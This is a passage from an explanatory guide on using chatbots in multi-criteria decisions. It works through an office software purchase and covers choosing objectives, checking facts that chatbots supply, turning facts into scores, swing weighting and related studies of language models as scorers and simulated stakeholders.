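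The first experiment gave no sign that the students missed objectives through lack of effort, since those who wrote the shortest lists didn't recognise the most new objectives afterwards. People may also tick too many objectives when given a ready-made list. As a partial check, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned (mentoring other employees) to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But it wasn't on the list that people ticked, so some over-ticking remains possible. Bond and colleagues also didn't test whether longer lists lead to better decisions, and missing an objective does no harm if all the options do equally well on it.

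The same thing happened at a company. In 1995 Keeney began interviewing 12 executives of Seagate Software individually about what the new firm should achieve. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. When the group saw the whole list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted.

Bond and colleagues think that people picture a decision narrowly and come up with only the objectives that this picture suggests. If so, outside prompts should help more than further thought. Somebody used to have to compile a master list of objectives for each kind of decision, but a chatbot can write one for almost any decision in a minute. This is the best argument for using a chatbot at this stage, and it fits with the findings of Bohanec and colleagues, who praised chatbots' lists of criteria for an electric car.

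### Fundamental and means objectives

A long list of objectives can still make a bad set of criteria. In a given decision, the decision maker cares about a fundamental objective for its own sake, and about a means objective only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. The same objective can be either, depending on the person. In an example from Bond and colleagues, "increase my knowledge" is a means objective for someone who takes a course only to earn more, but a fundamental one for someone who enjoys knowing things.

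The way to tell them apart is to ask why an objective matters. Suppose a chatbot adds "low licence fees" to the office's three criteria. Licence fees matter because they raise the yearly cost, and yearly cost is already on the list. If fees make up the same share of every supplier's cost, the new criterion has exactly the same scores as cost: 100 for A, 60 for B and 0 for C. With four equal weights, the totals become:

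- A: (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50
- B: (60 + 60 + 70 + 50) ÷ 4 = 60
- C: (0 + 0 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 50

C won with three criteria, but B now wins. The office has unintentionally raised the weight of cost from a third to a half by counting it twice in the list.

Asking why a criterion matters can also change one that looked sound. If the office cares about training days only because it pays employees while they attend the course, reducing training is just a means to lower cost, and those wages belong in the cost figure. With 20 employees at 200 euros a day, training costs 40,000 euros for A, 17,600 for B and 8,000 for C. Including these amounts shrinks A's first-year cost advantage over B from 24,000 euros to 1,600. If the office also minds the disruption, or the staff dread the course, training remains a separate criterion for that reason. The office can then count the wages under cost or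 under training, but shouldn't count them under both.

Means objectives are still useful. They suggest new options. For example, an office that wants short training might look for software its staff already know. Means objectives can also serve as measures. The office wants to keep customers' data from leaking, and because it can't observe future leaks, a security rating is a reasonable substitute. The rating stops being a reasonable substitute if the list also gives separate points for encryption and certificates that already count towards it.

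### How good a chatbot's objectives are

Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested whether a chatbot can produce a set of objectives that meets this standard. They used six decisions for which experienced analysts had already published objectives: evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, supplying energy to the US Department of Defense, planning cybersecurity, developing automated driving systems, and choosing early-stage drug projects. They avoided personal decisions because tastes differ too much for one list to serve as a benchmark.

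For each decision, Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o Mini two prompts. The simple prompt asked for a set of objectives, each starting with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added that the objectives had to be fundamental and explained nine properties of a good set, taken from Keeney's work. Simon and Siebert then separately rated whether each of the 12 sets had each property, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their ratings agreed closely, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the results.

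| Property | What it requires | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects it | 5 |
| Measurable | A clear measure exists | 5 |
| Operational | The necessary information is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | Nothing on the list is dispensable | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | 2.75 |
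| Decomposable | Each objective can be judged separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped | 2 |

The model's objectives were clear and measurable, but they formed poor sets. Eleven of the 12 answers had exactly 20 objectives, many of which were only means to other objectives. For automated driving, one was to minimise response time, which matters because it makes the car safer. Neither driving list included speed or comfort. Keeney, who reviewed the two evacuation lists, wrote that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", but that neither was good enough for a quality decision analysis. Both judgements can be true because people miss so many objectives on their own.

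The completeness scores depend on the published objectives, so they partly measure agreement with one group of experts. They also vary widely, from 6 and 5.5 for the defence energy lists to 1.5 and 3 for the cybersecurity lists. Simon and Siebert suspect that the model did well on energy because the original analysts had drawn their objectives from public documents, which it had probably seen in training. An office's own priorities are rarely in public documents, so it should expect more gaps in the model's lists.

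Explaining the nine properties hardly helped. The detailed prompt raised 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model mostly did not follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

Simon and Siebert then tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and drug decisions. *Step-by-step prompting* gave the model nine ways of thinking up objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. With *critique and revision*, the researchers told the model what was wrong with its list, without giving the solution, and asked for a better one. They measured the improvement with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random score from the new lists beats a random score from the old ones, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means no difference, and 1 means that every new score is higher. Step-by-step prompting alone reached 0.167, critique alone 0.231,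 and the two together 0.386. (The published scores reproduce the first two figures but give about 0.52 for the combination, so the gain may be larger than reported.)

With both techniques, each list shrank to six objectives. For cybersecurity, the score for nonredundancy rose from 2 to 5, and the score for decomposability rose from 1.5 to 4.5. But completeness rose only from 3 to 4, and for the drug decision it fell from 5 to 4.5. Better prompting removed most of the overlap between objectives but added few of the missing ones. The critique also came from experts in the method, who then rated the outcome themselves, and an office manager working alone doesn't have such experts.

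GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, produced all the rated sets. Simon and Siebert also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same pattern, although Gemini wrote shorter lists. No one seems to have published a repeat on the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well follow an instruction to leave out means objectives, so the low scores for redundancy and length are the most likely to be out of date.

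Even recent studies often use older models. In September 2026, Han and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to produce criteria for legal questions. Another language model judged which method came closest to the criteria that law students had written. With GPT-4o-mini, working through the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) one step at a time came closest in 40 of 75 cases, and a single prompt with all the instructions in only 13. This supports step-by-step prompting, but the single prompt led GPT-4o-mini to the students' final answer more often, in 80% of cases against 61% for the step-by-step method. A good answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used sensible criteria.

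### Building the list in four steps

Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure that gives the chatbot the parts it did well:

1. People write their own list of objectives. The chatbot then writes another, from a prompt that describes the decision and explains what makes a good set.
2. People merge the lists. If an objective appears on only one of them, they keep it if it is essential and doesn't repeat another.
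3. The chatbot improves the wording and measurability of each objective. People then group similar objectives and remove overlaps.
4. People check whether the whole set fits the decision, ideally with everyone who has a say in it.

People write their own list before seeing the chatbot's so that it doesn't anchor them. Experiments on deciding before seeing advice have examined this risk more directly. Bond and colleagues used the same order, which let them see what the master list added. The order also helps the office manager, because anything only on the handwritten list is probably a concern that the chatbot couldn't have known about.

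Suppose the office follows the procedure. The manager and two colleagues write down four objectives, and a chatbot adds several more:

| Objective | Listed by | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Low yearly cost | Both | Keeps it |
| Short training | Both | Keeps it, because of the disruption |
| Safe customer data | Both | Keeps it, with the security rating as the measure |
| Data export if we leave | Office | Makes it a requirement |
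| Works with a screen reader | Chatbot | Makes it a requirement |
| Low licence fees | Chatbot | Drops it, as part of yearly cost |
| Simple interface | Chatbot | Drops it, as a means to short training |
| Scalability | Chatbot | Drops it, since the office won't grow |

Items like the screen reader justify asking a chatbot, because one colleague needs it and nobody had thought of it. All three suppliers meet both requirements, so neither can affect the ranking, and the office keeps its original three criteria. It now has reasons for those criteria and two conditions to write into the contract. Scalability is under consideration because GPT-4o Mini listed it for both defence energy and cybersecurity, though the experts had not. It might be worth including for a growing company.

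In the third step, the chatbot can turn "short training" into "minimise the number of days before an employee can work without help". The new wording is clearer but doesn't mean quite the same thing, because an employee may finish a two-day course and still need help for a month. The office has to decide which meaning it intended before anyone collects the data.

Simon and Siebert demonstrated the procedure on the defence energy decision, starting with nine human objectives they had made up for the example and 12 from the chatbot. Merging left nine, and human editing reduced these to six. They note that senior officials might still regard "minimise vulnerability of supply and logistics" as a means to mission capability and safety. Merging also dropped two concerns from the human list, domestic energy jobs and political friction. Whether these count is a value judgment, so in a real decision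 the department, not the analyst editing the list, would have to make it. The example shows how the steps work, but nobody has yet compared lists made this way with lists made in other ways.

### Comparing the list with evidence

Another way to find missing criteria is to read what people say after living with a similar choice. *CritLens* does this with product reviews. GPT-5.2 first proposes a tree of criteria for the user's goal. The system cuts the reviews into short passages, groups those with similar meaning and uses GPT-5.2 to match each group to a criterion, if one applies. It then draws the passages as dots on a map, with those that match no criterion in grey. When the user circles a grey area, GPT-5.2 summarises it and proposes two or three new criteria, and the user decides whether to add them.

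In one case study, the head of procurement at a technology company used CritLens to choose printers for staff who work from home. The initial model's 15 detailed criteria covered 59.1% of the review text. In the densest grey area, the procurement head found 158 passages, mostly about clogged and failing printheads. Adding "printhead reliability" as a criterion moved the second-placed printer into first place. After 13 rounds of changes, coverage was 68.3% and the top three no longer changed. Coverage doesn't need to reach 100%, because reviews also contain stories about deliveries and other things irrelevant to the choice.

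This is some evidence that gaps remained a problem after GPT-4o Mini. The procurement head had earlier tried ChatGPT on reviews and complained that "the details I truly care about were completely missing". However, the same person helped design CritLens, and nobody measured how many of the gaps a second prompt to GPT-5.2 would have filled.

CritLens also helps users remove criteria, but it is easier to make mistakes here. In the second case study, a management professor chose Paris hotels for a team of executives on a three-day business trip. Four of the proposed criteria (distance to meetings, a workspace in the room, meeting facilities and quick check-in) matched no reviews. The professor deleted them because he or she thought the language model had invented them. But the executives may well care about the distance to their meetings. Hotel guests don't write about it because every guest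 has different meetings, and the user could find it on a map. A lack of matching reviews means that the user needs another source of data, and is little evidence of whether the criterion matters.

Eight students who tried the system gave it 4.13 out of 5 on two questions about discovering criteria, but only 3.38 on a third because the keywords on the map were hard to interpret. One student said that a conversation with a chatbot would be quicker for small purchases, which is probably right. For a large purchase, an office can use the same idea without the software. It can ask a chatbot to sort complaints from each supplier's current customers, then check which complaints fit none of the office's criteria.

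*LAMDA*, a method published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, has a language model turn a text into an influence diagram, which shows the decisions, the uncertain events and the things the decision maker values, with arrows for what depends on what. The program checks the draft for problems and has the model regenerate faulty parts. On a new set of typical decisions under risk, this led to better decisions than asking the model directly or telling it to reason step by step. A diagram can also include means objectives without scoring them separately. For example, a simple interface can sit between the choice of supplier and the time spent on training, to show how one affects the other.

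The researchers applied *LAMDA* to discussions among disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. It can also combine opinions from several sources, and they describe its diagrams as subject to human review. A review of the objectives should start with who took part in the discussions, since a diagram built from what experts said can easily leave out objectives that patients or shopkeepers would have raised.

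### What to delegate and what to keep

The chatbot can suggest a wide range of objectives. The user should describe the decision and the people it affects, then ask for more objectives than the decision needs, because striking out the extras takes seconds. The chatbot can also do most of the wording and suggest a measure for each objective. To check a measure, the user can imagine an option that scores well on it and ask whether that option would be satisfactory.

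The user has to decide what matters. In *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), a statement from Siebert's university, MCI, Simon says that "deciding what truly matters remains a human task". For example, the office has to decide whether the staff's dislike of training should count, however good the model is. To test a criterion, the office can picture two suppliers that differ only on that criterion. If it wouldn't care which one it got, it can drop the criterion.

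The user can look for missing criteria by asking what explains a gut preference. If the manager likes C and no criterion explains why, the list may be missing something. Bond and colleagues suggest asking friends and others who face the same decision, or trying an option before committing to it. For the office, a two-week trial of the software might reveal objectives that neither the staff nor the chatbot had listed.

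GPT-4o Mini's lists omitted some of the groups a decision affects. The evacuation lists left out the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives, and the drug lists left out the economic cost to society. A chatbot can help by naming affected groups, but the decision maker should decide whose concerns count, and the people in those groups are the best source on what their concerns are. Gathering those concerns can take a lot of work. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a study of future energy supply, researchers interviewed 16 stakeholders individually, let them brainstorm with a master list as a prompt, and arranged the results into a hierarchy with 11 measures. An office choosing software can do less, but it should at least ask the people who will use the software every day.

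## Collecting options, facts and scores

Once the office has settled its criteria, it can ask a chatbot to compare suppliers, and the chatbot often returns a finished table with a number in every cell. Producing that table involves three tasks: finding the suppliers, checking what each one costs and offers, and judging how good those facts are for this office. A search can establish which suppliers exist and what they charge, but it can't determine how good a price of 84,000 euros is for the office.

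Some systems merge these tasks by design. In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), a language model uses a written description of each option to score that option from 1 to 9 on every criterion. A weighted sum of the scores then determines the ranking. If such a system gives supplier B a 5 for cost, the office can't tell whether the model used the wrong price or used the right price but scored it by a different standard from the office's.

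### Finding the options

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students in which help from a language model increased the number of options they came up with. A longer list is useful only if the new options are eligible and the list includes the good ones.

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested this kind of search by having twenty web agents, language models that search and read web pages on their own, fill 228 tables from Korean sources. One question asks for every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and number of aircraft. There are nine such airlines, and an agent loses points for leaving one out or adding a tenth. The measure is F1, which combines the share of an agent's answers that are right with the share of right answers it found. One agent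 scored 92.8 out of 100 for finding the right items but only 53.7 for complete rows, in which every cell has to be correct. More searching and spending didn't close the gap.

A score of 92.8 is good, but a missing supplier is as hard to notice as a missing criterion. To check each answer table, Jeong had a separate agent compile the list again from the question alone, and kept the table only if the two lists agreed closely enough. The office can do a similar check by giving its question to a different chatbot without showing it the first list, then checking any name that appears on only one list. Both chatbots may still miss a small local supplier, so asking another office what it uses also helps.

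Agents also pad lists. *Table-as-Search* (2026) describes an agent that had to find 20 lighting merchants based in the United States. To reach 20, it included ineligible ones, such as Etsy sellers from other countries. Asking for every supplier that meets the office's two requirements (data export and screen reader support) is therefore safer than asking for "the ten best", which also leaves the chatbot to decide what "best" means.

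### Finding the facts

How far to trust a model with web search depends on the question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with search correctly answers 95.1% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. About 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Their own test, which is much harder, consists of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, with follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging system opened the sources to check whether they supported it. About 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this check when the model had web search, and about 60% failed when it didn't. These rates are approximate because the judging system's verdicts matched those of human checkers on 88% of claims about content.

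Often the source was real but didn't contain the claimed detail. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, because models built on their earlier mistakes. This is a reason to collect facts in a new chat rather than at the end of a long discussion about criteria.

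A published price is more like a SimpleQA question than a medical guideline. But business software often has no single price, because it depends on the number of users and the contract length. The right figure may exist only in a written offer, so the office should give the chatbot the offers as files.

A chatbot may link to a page it hasn't read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even though they had real search results. The paper also describes a test in which models were almost perfect at spotting wrong citations when they could open the source, but only 66–80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. A second chatbot can therefore help check citations if it has access to the same documents.

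Even when few cells are wrong, many tables contain an error. The agent in *SODIUM* (2026), which builds databases from web pages, got 91.8% of cells right but only 52.4% of whole tables. If each of the nine facts in the office's table independently had a 91.8% chance of being right, all nine would be right only 46% of the time. These tests used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably get more cells right. But even at 99% per cell, a table of 100 cells would contain at least one error 63% of the time.

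Jeong found that cells with open-ended text failed most often, while dates, names and other cells with a standard answer were usually correct. So "How many days of training does the supplier's plan include?" is a better question than "What is the training like?"

### Turning facts into scores

The office's straight-line scores for cost treat each euro saved as worth the same. Suppose the office has a budget of 85,000 euros and would have to postpone replacing its computers to pay more. Getting the bill down from 120,000 to 84,000 then matters a great deal, and getting it down further to 60,000 is merely pleasant. If the office considers the first saving nine times as valuable as the second, B's score for cost is 90 instead of 60:

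| Supplier | Yearly cost | Cost score, straight line | Total | Cost score, with budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 euros | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| B | 84,000 euros | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| C | 120,000 euros | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 |

B now wins, although the prices and weights haven't changed. It overtakes C once its cost score passes 80. If a chatbot draws the straight line without asking, it makes this choice for the office.

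A chatbot can still help to find the right curve by asking questions. It can ask whether the office would prefer the bill to fall from 120,000 to 84,000 euros or from 84,000 to 60,000, and how many times as good the preferred fall would be. The straight line implies that the first fall is 1.5 times as good as the second. If the office disagrees, it needs another curve.

When a chatbot gives scores directly, the curve is hidden, but it can be worked out. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a similar approach, fitting a statistical model to language models' choices between two hotel rooms that differ in view, floor and price. Dividing the effect of a view by the effect of one euro gives the view's value in euros. If a view adds 0.6 to a room's appeal and each euro takes away 0.02, the view is worth 30 euros. The researchers then compare such values with those of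 people. An office can run a simpler version by asking a chatbot to score several invented suppliers that differ only in price. The scores trace the curve, which the office can then accept or change.

### Tests of models as scorers

Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, used GPT-4 to score 13 local climate policies, such as green roofs and a ban on plastic bags, on 11 criteria. The criteria were cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, and nine aspects of quality of life, from health to aesthetics. Each prompt described one policy and one criterion and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then ranked the policies with TOPSIS, weighting all criteria equally. TOPSIS constructs an ideal option from the best value on each criterion and a worst option from the worst values, then measures how far each real option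 is from both. An option's result is its distance from the worst option divided by the sum of the two distances, so it runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

For comparison, members of the research group, mostly students and a few faculty members, scored 21 policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. They had received background information but weren't experts, so the researchers call the exercise an "informed assessment". The researchers averaged the scores, ranked the policies by nine methods, including TOPSIS, and combined the rankings.

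Eleven policies appear in both rankings, and the same four are at the top of each: two programmes for safer, more walkable streets, support for electric cars and bicycles, and nature-based measures such as wetlands. Bina and colleagues describe the overall result as "rough agreement". The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.74. Among the other seven policies, however, it is 0. Food rescue programmes, for example, rank tenth of the eleven with GPT-4's scores but fifth in the informed assessment. The comparison is fairer when both rankings use only TOPSIS and the quality-of-life criteria, but the correlation among those seven policies then drops to −0.46.

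These figures are imprecise because there were so few policies. Still, GPT-4's scores seem useful for picking out strong candidates for discussion, but of little use for ordering the rest. Bina and colleagues claim only that the scores are a credible starting point, to be revised as people debate them. Rejecting the policies at the bottom on this evidence would be a mistake. Agreement with the students also doesn't prove that the top four are right, because GPT-4 and the students may share popular opinions.

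Some of the scores are hard to trace. The table gives a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers 9 out of 10 for cutting emissions, the same as energy efficiency in buildings. But the reply the researchers print rates the ban at "4 to 5" and calls leaf blowers a relatively minor source of emissions. For adaptation, the table has 5 and the printed reply has 6. The table may have come from other runs, or somebody may have copied the numbers wrongly. Either way, a reader who sees only the table would take the 9 for a finding about emissions.

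GPT-4 rated aesthetics in the same way as emissions, although Bina and colleagues themselves suggest that policy makers should perhaps assess well-being only in consultation with representatives of the public.

Repeating a question and combining the answers makes a model's scores steadier. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared rankings by language models and human experts in two studies of 60 business models each. The language models' evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'. This helps when the aim is to predict what experts would say, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't have, such as the office's budget.

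*One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) reports the highest accuracy figures. It tested how well models grade suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality in categories such as "good" and "poor". Without help, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet reached F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Adding worked examples to the prompt, in one case along with step-by-step reasoning, raised the best results to between 0.72 and 0.78. Three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters), trained further (fine-tuned) on 500 examples, scored between 0.92 and 0.99, which the paper describes as human-expert level.

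This result is less impressive given what counted as the expert answer. For suppliers, that answer came from a formula that combines AHP weights with a technique for turning vague grades into numbers. Profit margin had a weight of 56.5% and delivery 26.2%. Within delivery, the formula gives late deliveries more weight (7.5% of the total) than punctual ones (4.5%), so a model that sensibly rates punctual suppliers higher may lose marks. The customer data was synthetic.

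In the supplier task, the fine-tuned models learned to imitate a formula, and anyone who has it can get every answer right with a spreadsheet. The unmodified models' low scores are harder to interpret, because those models were weak by today's standards and also lacked the weights, which put more than half the total on profit margin. Worked examples helped more when the prompt also stated the weights, which suggests that the missing weights explain some of the low scores.

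Human inputs need testing as well as AI inputs, because when GPT-4 and a group of students disagree about food rescue, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing both and presents two benchmark case studies.

### How errors in the data show

Most errors in a chatbot's table look like ordinary entries. These are typical ones for the office:

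| Fault | What the table shows | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price | Last year's price for B | The source has an old date or none |
| Invented figure | A security rating that nobody issued | The link is dead, or the page lacks the number |
| Missing option | A tidy list of three suppliers | A fresh search finds a fourth |
| Guess presented as a measurement | "4.4 days" of training | No source explains who counted the days, or how |

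A chatbot can give outdated prices even when newer ones are online, as Bohanec and colleagues found with electric cars. Asking for "the current price" doesn't solve this, because the answer looks the same whether or not the chatbot found a recent page. Jeong's questions about facts that change include a date, such as June 2026, which the user can compare with the date on the source.

Guesses are harder to spot, because a decimal point makes a number look measured. B's 4.4 training days could be an average from its customers or a chatbot's estimate based on similar software. If the true figure were 2.5 days, B's training score would rise from 70 to 94, and B would beat C by 67.9 to 66.7 even with cost scored on a straight line.

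An empty cell is better than a guess. The agent that padded its list of lighting merchants with foreign sellers also left many email addresses and phone numbers blank, because it often failed to reach the merchants' contact pages. The user could see that those details were missing, but the foreign sellers looked like valid results. The office should tell the chatbot to leave a cell empty when it finds no source, and to label any estimates.

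### A working rule

The chatbot may search and fill in the table, provided that every entry has a source and a date. The user confirms the entries and decides how facts become scores. For the office, part of the table might look like this:

| Supplier | Fact | Value | Source | Date | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yearly cost | 84,000 euros for 20 users, before tax | B's written offer | November 2026 | Yes |
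| B | Training | 4.4 days per employee | B's average for five customers | 2025 | Yes, as B's own figure |
| C | Security rating | 8 | Rating agency's website | October 2026 | Yes |
| A | Security rating | 4 | Chatbot's estimate | None | No, ask the agency |

To confirm an entry, the office opens the source and compares the number, the unit and the date. It also checks that the figures in a column are comparable, which B's price before tax and C's price after tax are not. The office can confirm all nine facts here, but in a larger table it would have to choose which entries to verify first.

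The table has no scores. The office enters its curve for each criterion in a spreadsheet, which calculates the scores from the confirmed facts, so correcting a price also corrects the score. The office should settle the curves before it sees any totals, because somebody who already favours B can easily find reasons for a curve that gives B 90 points.

Some criteria, such as how pleasant the software is to use, have no number to start from. For these, the office can describe in words what scores of 0, 50 and 100 mean, and let the staff who tried the software give the scores.

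## Setting the weights

The office has settled its facts and scores, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each of the three criteria. So far it has used equal weights, which made C the winner, but it never decided that the criteria were equally important.

### What a weight measures

In a weighted sum, the weight on a criterion measures how much the move from the worst to the best value on that criterion counts against the same move on the others. It therefore depends on how far apart the options are, though people tend to read it as a measure of general importance. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives the example of a buyer with a shortlist of five cars. Price deserves little weight if the prices differ by only £200, even if the buyer is careful with money, but it probably deserves more if they differ by £2,000.

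The manual also follows a family choosing a toaster. Fred, the father, cares most about even toasting. His elder daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist is above average at this, so the remaining difference hardly matters. Out of 100 points, the family gives 15 to evenness and 30 to the £12 difference in price. Fred still feels uneasy about the low number, as most people would, because it seems to contradict how much he cares about even toasting.

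*Swing weighting* is a way of asking for weights that keeps the ranges in view. According to the manual, most people who practise this kind of analysis now use it. For the office it works like this:

1. The office imagines a supplier with the worst value on everything: 120,000 euros a year, 10 days of training and a security rating of 4.
2. It asks which one of these it would most like to change to the best value. It picks cost, and gives the swing from 120,000 to 60,000 euros 100 points.
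3. It rates the other swings against that one. Cutting training from 10 days to 2 gets 60 points, and raising the security rating from 4 to 8 gets 40.
4. It divides each number by the sum, 200. The weights are 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for training and 0.2 for security.

Suppose the office had also asked a chatbot for weights, and the chatbot had suggested 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with a sensible-sounding paragraph on the importance of protecting data. With the straight-line scores, the totals are:

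| Supplier | Scores for cost, training, security | Office's weights | Chatbot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 60, 70, 50 | **61** | 59 |
| C | 0, 100, 100 | 50 | **70** |

B scores highest with the office's own weights and C with the chatbot's, each by 11 points. Both sets of weights add up to 1, and neither contains an arithmetic mistake.

The office can test its numbers without further calculation. It gave the cost swing as many points as the other two together, so it should be equally happy with A (best on cost, worst on the rest) and C (worst on cost, best on the rest). If everyone in the office would much rather have C than A, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

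When several people help set the weights, the manual recommends that they write down their ratings before discussing them. They then show their ratings, those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and after a discussion the decision maker or someone close to the decision maker settles the weight. If they can't agree, they can continue the analysis with two sets of weights, since different weights sometimes lead to the same choice.

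### Turning weights into prices

Few people have a feeling for whether security should count 0.2 or 0.4. When cost is one of the criteria, the office can translate any weight into money:

price of one unit = (weight of the criterion ÷ weight of cost) × (range of cost ÷ range of the criterion)

The range of cost is 60,000 euros and the range of security is 4 points, so under the office's weights a security point is worth (0.2 ÷ 0.5) × (60,000 ÷ 4) = 6,000 euros a year. Under the chatbot's weights it is worth (0.4 ÷ 0.3) × 15,000 = 20,000 euros. One less day of training per employee is worth 4,500 euros under the office's weights and 7,500 under the chatbot's, although both gave training a weight of 0.3. This is because the chatbot gave cost less weight, which raises the value in euros of an improvement on any other criterion.

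These prices also explain the result. C costs 36,000 euros more than B, but it requires 2.4 fewer training days and scores two points higher on security. These advantages are worth 10,800 + 12,000 = 22,800 euros at the office's prices and 18,000 + 40,000 = 58,000 euros at the chatbot's, so C is worth the extra cost only at the chatbot's prices.

Prices can also show that a disagreement about weights is really about facts. Suppose the office believes that a data breach would cost it 200,000 euros, and that each security point lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 3 percentage points. A point then saves 6,000 euros a year on average. If the chatbot assumes a reduction of 10 percentage points, it values a point at 20,000 euros. The office can ask for the evidence and change its own weight if the evidence is good. If the chatbot has no such reason, its 0.4 is only a guess at what offices in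 general want.

This translation into a single price per point works only if every euro counts the same. If the office has a tight budget, as in the earlier example, the price it would pay for a security point depends on how much it is already spending.

### The same preferences, different weights

Now a fourth supplier, D, offers a basic program for 20,000 euros a year, which widens the range of cost to 100,000 euros. The program needs 10 days of training and has a security rating of 4, so the other ranges stay the same. The office's preferences haven't changed, and it still values a security point at 6,000 euros.

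The weights still have to change. The cost swing was 60,000 euros and got 100 points. It is now 100,000 euros, so it should get 166.7 points, while training stays at 60 and security at 40. Dividing each score by the sum of 266.7 gives weights of 0.625 for cost, 0.225 for training and 0.15 for security.

| Supplier | New cost score | Total with the old weights | Total with the corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
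| A | 60 | 30 | 37.5 |
| B | 36 | 49 | 45.8 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 37.5 |
| D | 100 | 50 | **62.5** |

D wins easily with the corrected weights, and B stays ahead of C. With the old weights, C overtakes B and ties with D for first place. Keeping the old weights has raised the price of a security point from 6,000 to 10,000 euros, although nobody decided to raise it.

This mistake is easy to make in a chat. The user writes "add this supplier to the table", the chatbot rescales the cost scores and applies the existing weights, and the new totals look normal. One protection is to ask whether any range has changed. Another is to fix the ends of each scale beforehand, for example at the worst acceptable value and the best feasible one. The manual suggests this for options that arrive one at a time.

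### What people get wrong

People aren't especially good at setting weights, which makes it harder to defend always leaving them to the user. Decision analysts have long warned about two errors.

Fred's problem is called *range neglect*. People set weights from a general sense of importance and adjust too little, or not at all, for how much the options differ. If all the suppliers cost between 60,000 and 66,000 euros, the cost swing is a tenth of its former size and should get 10 points instead of 100. An office that still gives it 100, because "cost always comes first", is valuing a security point at 600 euros.

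*Splitting bias* means that a criterion gets more weight when somebody divides it into parts. The office gave security 40 points. If the list had contained encryption, access control and backups instead, the office might have given them 30, 25 and 25, or 80 in total. If the suppliers score the same on each part as they did on security as a whole, B's lead over C shrinks from 11 points to less than one (59.2 to 58.3). Chatbots make this error more likely because they tend to write long, overlapping lists, and the topic a chatbot describes in most detail can end up with the most weight. The office can avoid this by first weighting security as a whole and then dividing that weight among the parts.

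People's stated priorities can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people call important in an AI's answers with the answers they rate highly, and considers several reasons the two may be only weakly linked. One is that a feature's weight depends on the request, so no single summary of a person's priorities can be right for every request.

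All this is a reason to help people set weights. A chatbot that works out the price of a security point, or flags ratings that contradict a choice the user has just made, does what a good analyst would do. Whether the chatbot should also supply the weights is a separate question.

### Simulated stakeholders

Decision makers may want an AI to set the weights because the people whose preferences count are too many, too busy or too far away to ask. For example, a clinic can't consult its patients every time it draws up a schedule. Language models playing experts or stakeholders are always available, and some researchers already use them this way, as with the virtual experts in the AHP Guide experiment.

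*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) derives weights for ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where staff practise responding to attacks. Because convening real experts takes time and effort, Kampourakis and colleagues had ChatGPT 5 simulate a panel with four roles, including a security engineer and an operations manager. They told it to compare all the criteria in pairs, check that the consistency ratio was below 0.1 and report the weights. They describe the judgments as consistent, explainable and reproducible. But they asked for one matrix from the whole panel, so a reader can't see where the engineer and the manager would have disagreed. They also say that evaluators should adapt the weights to their own priorities, since an electricity company may care most about realism and a bank about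 analytics. This is good advice, but it leaves evaluators to do much of the weighting that the panel was supposed to do.

In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (October 2026), Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues tested simulated preferences before using them. They ran two studies on their own computers with Qwen3.5, a family of open models.

#### The clinic

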